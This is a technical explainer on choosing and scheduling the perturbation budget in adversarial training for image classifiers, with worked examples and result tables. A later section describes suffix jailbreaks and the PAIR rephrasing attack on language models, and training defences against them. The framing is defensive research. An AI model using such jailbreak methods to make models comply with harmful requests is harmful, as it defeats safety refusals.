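# Choosing and scheduling the perturbation budget in adversarial training

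## The perturbation budget and how adversarial training uses it

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model so that small, deliberate changes to its inputs do not make it fail. An image classifier that labels almost every test photograph correctly will usually mislabel a copy whose pixel values an attacker has changed, often by too little for a person to notice. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. In adversarial training, the training program alters each training image to make the current model err, then updates the model to give the altered image its correct label.

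The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), limits the alterations, because an attacker free to change everything could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. The training budget, ε_train, caps the alterations that the model learns from, and the test budget, ε_test, caps those used to attack the finished model. The two can differ, but researchers usually set them equal and keep ε_train constant for every image and every epoch (one pass through the training data). This is fixed-budget adversarial training, the baseline against which researchers compare the alternatives.

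### The objective

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

Here x is an input drawn from the data distribution 𝒟, y is its correct label, θ stands for the model's parameters, and δ is the alteration to x. The loss L grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed alteration that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem of choosing parameters that keep this worst-case loss low. The budget ε appears only in the constraint on δ. When ε = 0, δ must be zero and the formula becomes ordinary training.

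A norm measures the size of δ, and the set of all alterations with norm at most ε is the norm ball of radius ε. For images, the norm is usually ℓ∞, the largest change to any single pixel value. The ball is then a box, because each pixel value can change by up to ε in either direction, independently of the others. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. At ε = 8/255, all of them can change at once, each by up to 8 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

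Under the ℓ2 norm, which is ordinary Euclidean length, the pixels instead share one budget, and an attacker can concentrate it on a few of them or spread it thinly. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74. That is more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 128/255 that Gowal, Qin and colleagues use on the same dataset in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020). A value of ε is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the norm.

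### One step of the attack, for one pixel

Finding the exact inner maximum is NP-hard, as Gowal and colleagues note, so training relies on an approximation. The usual one is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which starts from a random point in the ball and repeats the update

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{proj}_{\varepsilon}\Big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big)\Big)$$

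where α is the step size and proj_ε moves any δ that has left the ball back to the nearest point inside it.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and a step of 2 on the 0–255 scale, so a pixel with value 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108. Suppose the random start puts the pixel at 105 and the gradient of the loss with respect to it is +0.003. Brightening the pixel would raise the loss, and PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it moves the pixel up a full step, to 107. If the gradient is positive again, the next step leads to 109, which is outside the budget, and the projection returns the pixel to 108. On the third step the gradient may well turn negative, because the other 3,071 values have also been moving, and the pixel then drops to 106. Pixels must also stay within the 0–255 scale, so a pixel at 252 cannot rise above 255, whatever the budget.

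Mądry and colleagues ran seven such steps per training image, enough to move a pixel 14 of the 16 levels in its allowed range. The program then uses the altered image as a normal training example and updates the parameters once. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, as does the update, so this training takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

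Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, supports this shortcut. Under the theorem, the gradient of the loss at the worst-case point is a valid descent direction for the whole min-max objective. Strictly, the theorem does not apply to neural networks trained with PGD, because it assumes a continuously differentiable function and an exact maximum, and they have neither. The case for the method is experimental. For a handful of images, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They acknowledge that a much worse point could still exist in the ball, but gradient methods seem unlikely to find it.

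### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried at a stated test budget. Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure, because a better attack could fool the model on more inputs. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% clean accuracy. At a test budget of 8/255, its robust accuracy was 50.0% against seven PGD steps and 45.8% against twenty. Gowal and colleagues found a much wider gap between attacks when they trained one large network with MART, a variant of adversarial training that treats misclassified examples differently. Its robust accuracy was 71.08% against twenty-step PGD but 60.63% against a stronger set of attacks.

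Such discrepancies are the reason for AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks that is now the standard test. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size as it runs. One version raises the loss, and the other pushes the input towards particular wrong classes. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the input that changes the prediction. The fourth, Square, uses random search and no gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. In one experiment in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), a face-recognition network with a privacy defence kept 88.8% accuracy against Square alone at ε = 0.031, and 0% against the ensemble.

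AutoAttack can still overstate robustness. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, one CIFAR-10 entry scores 75.28% under AutoAttack and 73.10% under an attack adapted to that model. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang et al., 2023) found that AutoAttack's default iteration limits stop the search too early on some images.

### Margin

Instead of fixing a budget and looking for the worst alteration inside it, one can ask how large a budget the attacker would need. The answer for a given input is its margin, which Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, define as the length of the shortest alteration that makes the model misclassify it:

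$$d_{\theta}(x,y)=\min \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that the model misclassifies } x+\delta$$

An input the model already misclassifies has margin zero. An input withstands every attack at budget ε exactly when its margin exceeds ε. True robust accuracy at ε is therefore the share of test inputs with margins above ε.

A one-dimensional example shows this. Each input is a single grey level, and the model labels anything below 100 "dark" and everything else "light". The test set has ten points. The truly dark ones are at 70, 88, 95, 98 and 105, and the truly light ones are at 103, 106, 109, 115 and 140. The model misclassifies the dark point at 105, so that point has margin zero. For the other nine, the margin is the distance to 100, which gives 30, 12, 5 and 2 for the dark points and 3, 6, 9, 15 and 40 for the light ones.

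| Test budget | Points with a larger margin | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9 of 10 | 90% (the clean accuracy) |
| 4 | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| 8 | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| 16 | 2 of 10 | 20% |

A single row of this table can miss differences that appear in another. If the dark point at 70 were at 91 instead, robust accuracy at 8 would stay at 50%, but at 16 it would fall from 20% to 10%. Liang and colleagues argue on similar grounds that accuracy at one preset ε is often a bad measure of robustness, and that the margins of individual inputs carry more information. Averaging robust accuracy over all test budgets from zero to some target partly addresses this problem. This average is called expected robustness, and for the original ten points and a target of 8 it is 70%.

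True robust accuracy cannot rise as the test budget grows, because a larger ball contains every smaller one. If measured accuracy does rise, the attack is missing failures at the larger budget. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi et al., 2026) reports such a case in a network trained at 8/255 with an attack that saves computation by taking one large step instead of several small ones. Tested with the same attack, the network did badly at 2/255 and well at 6/255. It had learned to resist perturbations of about the size used in training, but smaller ones still fooled it. The accuracy of such networks drops to nearly zero against multi-step PGD. The training objective requires low loss throughout the ball, and an attack that always lands at one distance does not enforce that.

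### Where the usual budgets come from

Mądry and colleagues wanted the allowed set to capture perceptual similarity, meaning that an altered image should still look like the original. They used budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with grey values between 0 and 1. They did not derive either number from a measurement of human vision. The MNIST budget is almost ten times larger, presumably because a digit drawn in near-black and near-white stays legible under much larger changes.

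The perturbation budget ε has an upper limit. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guess. Mądry and colleagues made this objection to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, which was possible only because the attack was weak.

Below the ceiling, the choice of ε is mostly convention. The benchmark tracks surveyed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) use ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Ding and colleagues call the setting of ε arbitrary and cite studies in which commonly used budgets allowed changes that people could see. The convention also varies slightly, with several RobustBench entries using 0.031 (about 7.9/255) instead of 8/255. Results at 8/255 are comparable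 because nearly everyone uses it, but that budget is a poor guide to what a real attacker could or would do.

On RobustBench, an ordinary undefended network has 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.0% robust accuracy at the conventional budget of 8/255. The entry for Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy. The top-ranked model, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, reaches 93.68% and 73.71%, so it still misclassifies about one image in four under attack. The list is incomplete, and its newest entries date from 2024. Wu, Song and colleagues reported 95.76% and 74.97% in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). On ImageNet at 4/255, the most robust model in Bunzel's survey has 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy.

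Making a model robust at these budgets usually lowers its clean accuracy somewhat. Bunzel compared the CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design, and found that the leaderboard models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. For CIFAR-100 the gap was 17.5 points.

### Three choices inside one number

Fixed-budget training uses a single value of ε to make three separate choices. The first is the size of the budget. According to Ding and colleagues, too small a training budget leaves the model without robustness, and too large a one lowers its accuracy. Matching ε_train to ε_test is the natural default, and Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, find that it usually gives the best accuracy at the matched budget.

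The trainer can apply the full ε from the first epoch, or start near zero and raise it over a set number of epochs, a schedule known as a budget ramp or epsilon warm-up. One reason to start with a small budget is that a strong attack can prevent a network from learning. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some ended up predicting the same class for every input, even though they could learn to classify unaltered images accurately when trained on those instead.

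Finally, the trainer can set one budget for all examples or give each its own, ε_i. Ding and colleagues think a single budget is probably suboptimal because some images are more ambiguous than others. For example, if we treat the ten grey levels as training data, a budget of 8 around the dark point at 98 covers 90 to 106, which includes the light point at 103. To fit both examples, the model would have to classify 103 as both dark and light, which no threshold can do. A budget of 8, or even 16, around the dark point at 70 causes no such conflict.

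## Training at one budget and testing at another

Adversarial training usually uses the same budget as the test, but a defender rarely knows what budget an attacker will use. Hou and Liu measured the effect of a mismatch by training separate networks with PGD at budgets of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, then testing each network at all five budgets with twenty-step PGD. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes), and two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet-28-10. The table below gives the accuracies in per cent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the best in each column in bold.

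| Training budget | Test 0 (clean) | Test 1/255 | Test 2/255 | Test 4/255 | Test 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | **95.09** | 57.86 | 8.94 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 1/255 | 93.09 | **86.80** | 76.80 | 51.01 | 20.50 |
| 2/255 | 91.11 | 85.81 | **79.28** | 61.39 | 28.68 |
| 4/255 | 88.51 | 83.92 | 78.61 | 65.51 | 36.57 |
| 8/255 | 84.07 | 80.27 | 75.82 | **65.71** | **43.10** |

In four of the five columns, the best network is the one whose training budget equals the test budget. The exception is the test budget of 4/255, where the network trained at 8/255 classifies 65.71% of images correctly and the one trained at 4/255 classifies 65.51%, a difference of 20 images out of 10,000. Across all three datasets and both networks, the matched budget is best in 24 of 30 columns. In the other six, the next larger training budget is best, by between 0.2 and 1.6 percentage points.

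The count of 24 somewhat overstates the case for matching. Ordinary training does best in all six clean columns, as expected, and at 8/255 the grid has no larger training budget to compare. In the other 18 columns, the matched budget does best in 12 and the next larger budget in six. Some of the 12 margins are tiny, such as 81.91% against 81.90% for the larger network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The best training budget in this grid is therefore always the test budget or the next one up.

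Hou and Liu also ran AutoAttack on the CIFAR-10 networks. For ResNet-18, the ranking of the networks stays the same in every column, and the 8/255 network's lead at a test budget of 4/255 grows to 0.9 points. That network's robust accuracy at 8/255 falls to 31.29%, well below the 44.04% that RobustBench lists for Mądry and colleagues' model. These networks are weak for their budget, so I would give more weight to their ranking than to their accuracies. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* finds the same dependence on the training budget in a smaller comparison.

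In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a network trained at a budget of 0.1 was only moderately robust, while one trained at 0.2 also remained robust at larger test budgets.

### What a smaller training budget costs and gains

Training at 4/255 instead of 8/255 raises clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.4 points and lowers robust accuracy at 8/255 by 6.5 points. At the smallest training budgets, increasing the budget gains much more robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost. The next table lists the ResNet-18 networks in order of increasing training budget.

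| Increase in training budget | Clean accuracy lost | Gain at 8/255 under PGD | Gain at 8/255 under AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1/255 | 2.00 | 20.50 | 7.12 |
| 1/255 to 2/255 | 1.98 | 8.18 | 10.83 |
| 2/255 to 4/255 | 2.60 | 7.89 | 8.83 |
| 4/255 to 8/255 | 4.44 | 6.53 | 4.51 |

The last doubling raises robust accuracy under AutoAttack by about one point for each point of clean accuracy lost. The tradeoff is worse on CIFAR-100, where the same network loses 5.5 points of clean accuracy and gains 4.2 points of robust accuracy under PGD.

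Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose a fraction q of inputs arrive with the worst alteration at 8/255, the rest arrive unaltered, and all errors are equally harmful. On CIFAR-10, the network trained at 8/255 then makes fewer errors than the one trained at 4/255 only if 6.53q exceeds 4.44(1 − q), which happens when q is above about 40%. With the AutoAttack figures, the threshold is about 50%. These thresholds don't apply if a defender expects attacks to be rare but very harmful, because the errors would no longer count equally.

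Training with even a very small budget greatly improves accuracy against very small attacks. Training at 1/255 lowers clean accuracy by two points and raises accuracy at 1/255 from 57.86% to 86.80%. But when the same network is tested at 8/255, its accuracy under AutoAttack is only 7.12%.

### Why robustness falls off beyond the training budget

The training objective depends only on the loss inside the ball of radius ε_train. Take a model that labels grey levels below some threshold "dark" and the rest "light", with one dark training point at 90 and one light one at 110. At a training budget of 4, the dark point must stay dark up to 94 and the light point must stay light down to 106. All thresholds between 94 and 106 satisfy this equally well, but a threshold of 95 gives the dark point a margin of only 5, so an attack with a budget of 8 succeeds. Training at 8 narrows the choice to thresholds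 between 98 and 102, and the attack then fails on both points.

In the grid, accuracy declines gradually as the test budget grows, with no abrupt drop at the training budget. This is partly because the usual loss keeps decreasing as predictions inside the ball become more confident, so training tends to push the boundary further out. The drop in accuracy between two test budgets is the share of images whose margins lie between them, as far as PGD can find the failures. For the ResNet-18 trained at 1/255, accuracy falls by 6.3 points over the first 1/255 of test budget, by 10.0 over the next, and by 12.9 per 1/255 between 2/255 and 4/255. The corresponding drops for the network trained at 8/255 are 3.8, 4.5 and 5.1.

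Adversarial training can still have an effect at budgets where robust accuracy is close to zero. Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, measured how hard a successful alteration is to find. Using only images on which the attack can succeed, they picked random directions in input space and measured how wide an angle around each one an attacker must search to find an alteration that works. The average angle is the adversarial sparsity. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, it was 0.18 radians (about 10 degrees) for an ordinary ResNet-18 and 0.55 radians (about 32 degrees) for an adversarially trained one.

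At much larger budgets both networks had almost no robust accuracy, yet the trained network's sparsity was more than five times higher. Training had removed many, but not all, of the harmful alterations. This helps against an attacker who can search only some directions, but PGD needs just one successful alteration and usually finds it. Olivier and Raj also found a local peak in sparsity at the training budget. They suggest that for some images, training removes harmful alterations at the surface of the ball but leaves some inside it.

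### The accuracy frontier

Each trained network is a point on a plot of clean accuracy against robust accuracy at a fixed test budget. Varying only ε_train traces a curve. The accuracy frontier is the part of this curve where no other point is better on both axes. For the ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, tested at 8/255, the frontier runs from 95.09% clean and 0% robust accuracy to 84.07% clean and 43.10% robust accuracy.

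The frontier helps to distinguish better methods from those that only strike a different balance between clean and robust accuracy. A method with higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy than fixed-budget training at 8/255 may be no better than fixed-budget training at a smaller ε. For this reason, *Overfitting or Underfitting?* (2020) trained networks by several methods at every budget from 2/255 to 10/255 and compared the resulting curves. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) also varied the training budget to move its method along the trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack.

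Other settings can also trade clean accuracy against robustness. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, adds a penalty, weighted by λ, to the ordinary loss when a perturbation changes the model's prediction. Gowal and colleagues treated the training budget as an alternative to this weight and found that plain adversarial training could close the gap to TRADES with a somewhat larger budget. In Hou and Liu's experiments, lowering the budget worked far better than lowering λ. TRADES with λ = 0.2 reached 91.49% clean accuracy but only 3.31% under attack at 8/255, whereas plain adversarial training with a budget of 2/255 reached 91.11% and 28.68%. They tried only two values of λ, so this does not establish that the budget is generally the better control.

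All these curves come from training with the same budget for every example. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) reports that giving each example its own budget improves the trade-off.

### Expected robustness

A frontier drawn for one test budget leaves out all the budgets in between. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, proposed expected robustness to include them. If Acc_t is the accuracy at test budget t, expected robustness up to a target ε is

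$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\varepsilon]}=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\int_0^{\varepsilon}\mathrm{Acc}_t\,dt$$

This is the area under the accuracy curve divided by its width. It also equals the average margin divided by ε, with every margin above ε counted as ε. For the ten grey levels above, the margins capped at 8 average 5.6, and 5.6/8 is again 70%.

Real evaluations measure accuracy at only a few budgets, so the integral needs an approximation. The trapezoidal rule joins neighbouring measurements with straight lines. The accuracy over each interval is then the mean of the values at its two ends, and wider intervals count for more. For two of the ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, the calculation is:

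| Test budgets | Width, in units of 1/255 | Mean accuracy, trained at 4/255 | Mean accuracy, trained at 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1/255 | 1 | 86.2 | 82.2 |
| 1/255 to 2/255 | 1 | 81.3 | 78.0 |
| 2/255 to 4/255 | 2 | 72.1 | 70.8 |
| 4/255 to 8/255 | 4 | 51.0 | 54.4 |
| Weighted average | 8 | 64.5 | 64.9 |

The two networks are almost tied, although their clean accuracies differ by 4.4 points. The network trained at 4/255 is ahead over the lower half of the range, and the other makes up the difference over the upper half. Training at 2/255 gives 61.5%, training at 1/255 gives 55.3%, and ordinary training gives 14.9%.

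Ngnawé and colleagues measure accuracy in steps of 1/255, which is finer than this grid. The coarser grid makes little difference here, since adding Hou and Liu's results for 5, 6 and 7/255 changes each average by no more than about 0.1 points. The choice of attack matters more, since the order reverses with the AutoAttack figures, to 57.2% for training at 4/255 and 56.5% for training at 8/255. A lead of less than a point is not a good reason to prefer either budget.

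The weighting of test budgets can also change how networks rank. Hou and Liu take a plain average over five test budgets, three of which are 2/255 or smaller, and on that average the network trained at 4/255 leads by 70.62% to 69.79%. Expected robustness weights all budgets up to the target equally, but Ngnawé and colleagues note that a user can substitute any distribution of attacks that seems realistic. The measure equals clean accuracy if all the weight is on zero and ordinary robust accuracy if it is all on ε.

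### Drawing the training budget at random

One response to an uncertain test budget is to vary the training budget. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) did this in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* when they trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet, because they had observed that networks trained at a fixed ε became robust only at that value. They drew a separate budget for each altered image, between 0 and 16 on the 0–255 scale. The draws came from a normal distribution centred on zero, with the sign dropped, so small budgets were more common than large ones and the average was about 5.8.

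The resulting accuracy was nearly the same at every test budget: 73.5% at 2, 74.0% at 4, 74.5% at 8 and 73.9% at 16, with 77.6% on unaltered images. But these figures are for the kind of single-step gradient attack used in training. Against an iterative version of that attack, accuracy was 29.1% at a budget of 2 and 1.5% at 16.

Fixed budgets probably also worked so badly because the attack was single-step, since Teymourian and colleagues saw the same weakness to smaller perturbations after single-step training. The PGD-trained networks in the grid do not have this weakness. The one trained at 8/255 scores 80.27% at 1/255. With PGD, a random budget mainly changes how much weight training gives to small and large attacks. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reused the random budgets of Kurakin and colleagues on MNIST and CIFAR-10, again with single-step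 attacks.

Drawing ε uniformly between zero and the target has a more direct justification. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that the average training loss under such draws is the loss counterpart of expected robustness. Hou and Liu used uniform draws with PGD to train ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was 87.59%, and robust accuracy was 67.01% at 4/255 and 39.21% at 8/255. Expected robustness, computed by the trapezoidal rule, was 65.6%, which is 0.7 points higher than with fixed training at 8/255. Compared with fixed training at 4/255, uniform draws lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 points and raised robust accuracy at 8/255 by 2.6 points.

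A second experiment in the same paper, with budgets from 0 to 0.3 on a different scale, had the opposite result. Expected robustness was about 46.4% with uniform draws and 47.4% with fixed training at the largest budget. Compared with the fixed budget, uniform draws raised clean accuracy from 79.1% to 84.4% but lowered accuracy at the largest budget from 12.2% to 3.6%. Random budgets are therefore a compromise between small and large fixed budgets, and they don't consistently improve even expected robustness, the measure they target.

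### A network that takes the budget as an input

A network trained on many budgets has to use the same parameters against all of them. The threat-conditional network of Hou and Liu relaxes this by taking ε as a second input alongside the image. The program first converts ε into a list of sines and cosines at random frequencies. A small extra network turns this list into a scale and a shift for each channel, which is one of the parallel feature maps that a layer computes:

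$$h \leftarrow (1+\Gamma(\varepsilon))\odot h + B(\varepsilon)$$

Here h is the layer's output, Γ(ε) and B(ε) are the learned adjustments, and ⊙ multiplies channel by channel. The additions increase the parameter count by 4.6%. During training, the program draws a budget ε from the same five values as in the grid, attacks the image at that budget, and gives the network that ε as input. It draws zero more often than the other values, which favours clean accuracy.

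The main results assume that the ε input matches the attacker's budget. Under this assumption, the ResNet-18 version on CIFAR-10 has 93.85% clean accuracy and 45.16% accuracy at 8/255, and averages 74.66% over the five test budgets. The fair comparison is with five separate networks from which the defender always picks the one matched to the attacker's budget. These average 73.96%, slightly less than the single network, which has about a fifth of their total parameters.

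In practice a defender usually cannot tell whether an image has been altered, let alone by how much. Wrong settings have very unequal effects:

| ε input | Clean | Test 1/255 | Test 2/255 | Test 4/255 | Test 8/255 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matches the test budget | 93.85 | 87.46 | 80.49 | 66.36 | 45.16 | 74.66 |
| Always 0 | 93.85 | 86.60 | 74.50 | 44.93 | 11.68 | 62.31 |
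| Always 1/255 | 92.86 | 87.46 | 79.48 | 58.06 | 22.16 | 68.00 |
| Always 8/255 | 87.44 | 83.73 | 79.58 | 69.80 | 45.16 | 73.14 |

With the input set to zero, accuracy under an attack at 8/255 is 11.68%. With the input fixed at 8/255, the network loses 6.4 points of clean accuracy but is otherwise hardly worse. At a test budget of 4/255, its accuracy is 3.4 points higher than with the correct setting. Its expected robustness is 68.3%, compared with 68.1% when the setting is always correct. Under PGD, a defender could therefore leave the input at 8/255 and still do better on average than with any of the fixed-budget networks.

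Most of this advantage disappears under AutoAttack. At 8/255, the conditional ResNet-18 scores 25.28%, while the one trained at 8/255 scores 31.29%. For the larger WideResNet, the scores are 24.47% and 37.51%. The conditional network also trails the matched networks at 2/255 and 4/255, and leads only at 1/255. Hou and Liu's own figures therefore contradict their claim that their network matches or beats the best fixed-budget network at every test budget and under every attack. PGD apparently misses many more failures in the conditional network than in the others, so its PGD results are a poor basis for comparison.

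The results on Tiny-ImageNet are weaker even under PGD. The ResNet-18 version scores below the matched network at all five budgets, and the WideResNet version scores 21.82% at 8/255, compared with 39.61% for the matched network. Hou and Liu acknowledge that the method needs the threat level as an input, and leave the case of an unknown budget to future work.

### Short adversarial suffixes in language models

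The advantage of matching the training budget to the test budget is less clear for text. Hou and Liu trained a news article classifier against TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with similar ones, and varied how different the replacements could be. The largest training budget gave the best robust accuracy at four of the six test budgets and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.1 points. Matching gave the best robust accuracy only at the largest test budget.

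Training at a smaller budget than the one used in testing can be enough when the budget is a length. In a suffix jailbreak, an attacker appends M tokens (words or word fragments) to a harmful request so that a language model complies instead of refusing. Here, M is the perturbation budget. Longer suffixes make stronger attacks, but generating them during training takes more time and memory. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) argues that training on suffixes whose length grows as √M is enough to resist suffixes of length M.

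Their proof concerns a much simpler model, a one-layer linear transformer that solves regression problems from examples in its prompt. The prompt contains N unaltered examples with d features each, and the attacker appends M more examples, altering each within a fixed radius. For a model trained against M_train altered examples and tested against M_test, the error satisfies

$$\text{error}\le O(d)+O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right)+O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

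The last term comes from two effects. The damage from an attack grows with M_test² and with the square of the model's weights. Training against M_train altered examples shrinks those weights roughly as 1/M_train², so their square shrinks as 1/M_train⁴. So if the attacker's suffix becomes four times longer, doubling the training length keeps the term constant.

The bound limits the damage from the attack but does not guarantee that the model predicts well, because its first term, of order d, is as large as the error of a model that always answers zero. The argument for applying the result to real language models depends on the experiments.

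Fu and colleagues trained five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B, to refuse harmful requests with adversarial suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens attached, then attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the attack success rate by at least 30% in every setting, including against suffixes six times as long as those used in training. Training Vicuna-7B took 13.8 hours with 20-token suffixes and 20.4 hours with 50-token suffixes.

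When testing used the same attack method as training, the success rate rose with √M_test/M_train, with a correlation above 0.7 for all five models. This fits the theory but does not confirm the square root specifically, because other ratios that rise with the test length and fall with the training length could also correlate with the success rate. Against other suffix attacks, the relationship often disappeared. For two of these attacks, this was because training had cut the success rate to nearly zero in most cases, leaving little variation to explain. For Llama-3-8B, two further attacks also showed no significant correlation, although training kept their success rates at or below 50%.

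The difference from images may come from what the budget limits. Raising ε for an image allows larger changes to every pixel than training covered. A longer suffix adds more tokens from the same vocabulary, so a model that has learned to refuse despite 20 meaningless tokens may need to learn little more to refuse despite 120. This reasoning does not extend to attacks that rewrite the whole request. One such attack, PAIR, uses a second language model to rephrase the prompt. It succeeded 84% of the time against the original Vicuna-7B, 42% after training on 20-token suffixes, and 55% after training on 50-token suffixes.

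## Training above the budget that will be tested

In Hou and Liu's grid, the next larger training budget did better than the matched one in six of the 18 columns where the comparison was possible. One likely reason is that a network is less robust on new images than on its training images. If training at 8/255 gives most training images margins just above 8/255, similar test images will often have margins below it. A somewhat larger training budget might raise those margins above 8/255.

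The one-threshold model shows how training above the tested budget could help. With a dark training point at 90 and a light one at 110, training at a budget of 8 allows any threshold from 98 to 102. A new dark image at 91 then has a margin between 7 and 11, so an attack with a budget of 8 may succeed. Training at 9.6 allows only thresholds from 99.6 to 100.4, which give the new image a margin of at least 8.6, enough to withstand that attack. Even in this simple model, the training budget can't be raised much further, because above 10 no threshold satisfies both training points.

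In deep networks the shortfall can be large. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) defines the robust generalization gap as robust accuracy on the training images minus that on the test images. This gap widens as training goes on. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares CIFAR-10 networks trained at 2, 4, 6 and 8/255. Robust accuracy on the test images peaks and then declines, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. This robust overfitting is mild at 2/255 and worse at larger budgets. A larger training budget therefore also widens the gap it is meant to offset, and it takes an experiment to find out which effect is larger.

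### Increases of 10 and 20 per cent

In 2020, Gowal and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.8/255 and 9.6/255, and tested every network at 8/255 using Auto-PGD and an attack that aims at specific wrong classes. They did this with the standard training images alone, then with 500,000 extra images that an ordinary classifier had labelled. To limit robust overfitting, they kept the parameters from the point in training with the best robust accuracy on held-out images. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

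| Method and training budget | Clean | Robust at 8/255 | Clean, extra images | Robust at 8/255, extra images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain, 8/255 | 84.85 | 50.80 | 90.93 | 58.41 |
| Plain, 8.8/255 | 82.13 | 51.65 | 90.16 | 58.72 |
| Plain, 9.6/255 | 83.60 | 51.81 | 89.39 | 58.77 |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 82.74 | 51.91 | 88.36 | 59.45 |
| TRADES, 8.8/255 | 82.93 | 52.80 | 86.86 | 59.21 |
| TRADES, 9.6/255 | 81.85 | 52.50 | 85.79 | 58.64 |

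The figures for plain training at 8/255 are averages over ten runs, whose robust accuracies had a spread of ±0.23 points, or ±0.25 with the extra images. Without extra images, the larger budgets gain 0.85 and 1.01 points, about four times the spread. All the other rows are from the better of two runs, chosen on the held-out images. This selection favours the larger budgets, but only by about 0.13 points at most if the spread is a standard deviation, so the gain is probably real.

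With the extra images, the gains shrink to 0.31 and 0.36 points, and after the same allowance they are smaller than the spread. This fits the explanation above, since more training data should narrow the generalization gap and leave less of a gap for a larger budget to compensate for.

The loss of clean accuracy is hard to measure without the extra images. Clean accuracy varied by ±1.20 points across the ten baseline runs, and it was higher for the network trained at 9.6/255 than for the one trained at 8.8/255. With the extra images, clean accuracy varied by only ±0.25 points and fell by 0.8 and 1.5 points, so the loss is clear, though the benefit is uncertain.

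Other changes to training can easily add a point too. In the same study, raising the batch size from 128 to 512 added 0.88 points of robust accuracy, and averaging the network's weights over many training steps added about 1.4. Gowal and colleagues left the larger budget out of the recipe for their best models, though they thought learning when to use a larger budget might be critical to understanding robust generalization.

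### TRADES as a rival control

TRADES also trades clean accuracy for robustness, through the weight on its penalty. Hou and Liu call this weight λ, but the usual symbol is β:

$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,f_\theta(x)\big)$$

Here f_θ(x) is the list of probabilities the model assigns to the classes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL is zero when two such lists match and grows as they become more different. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second term penalises any change in the prediction under attack, regardless of the correct label.

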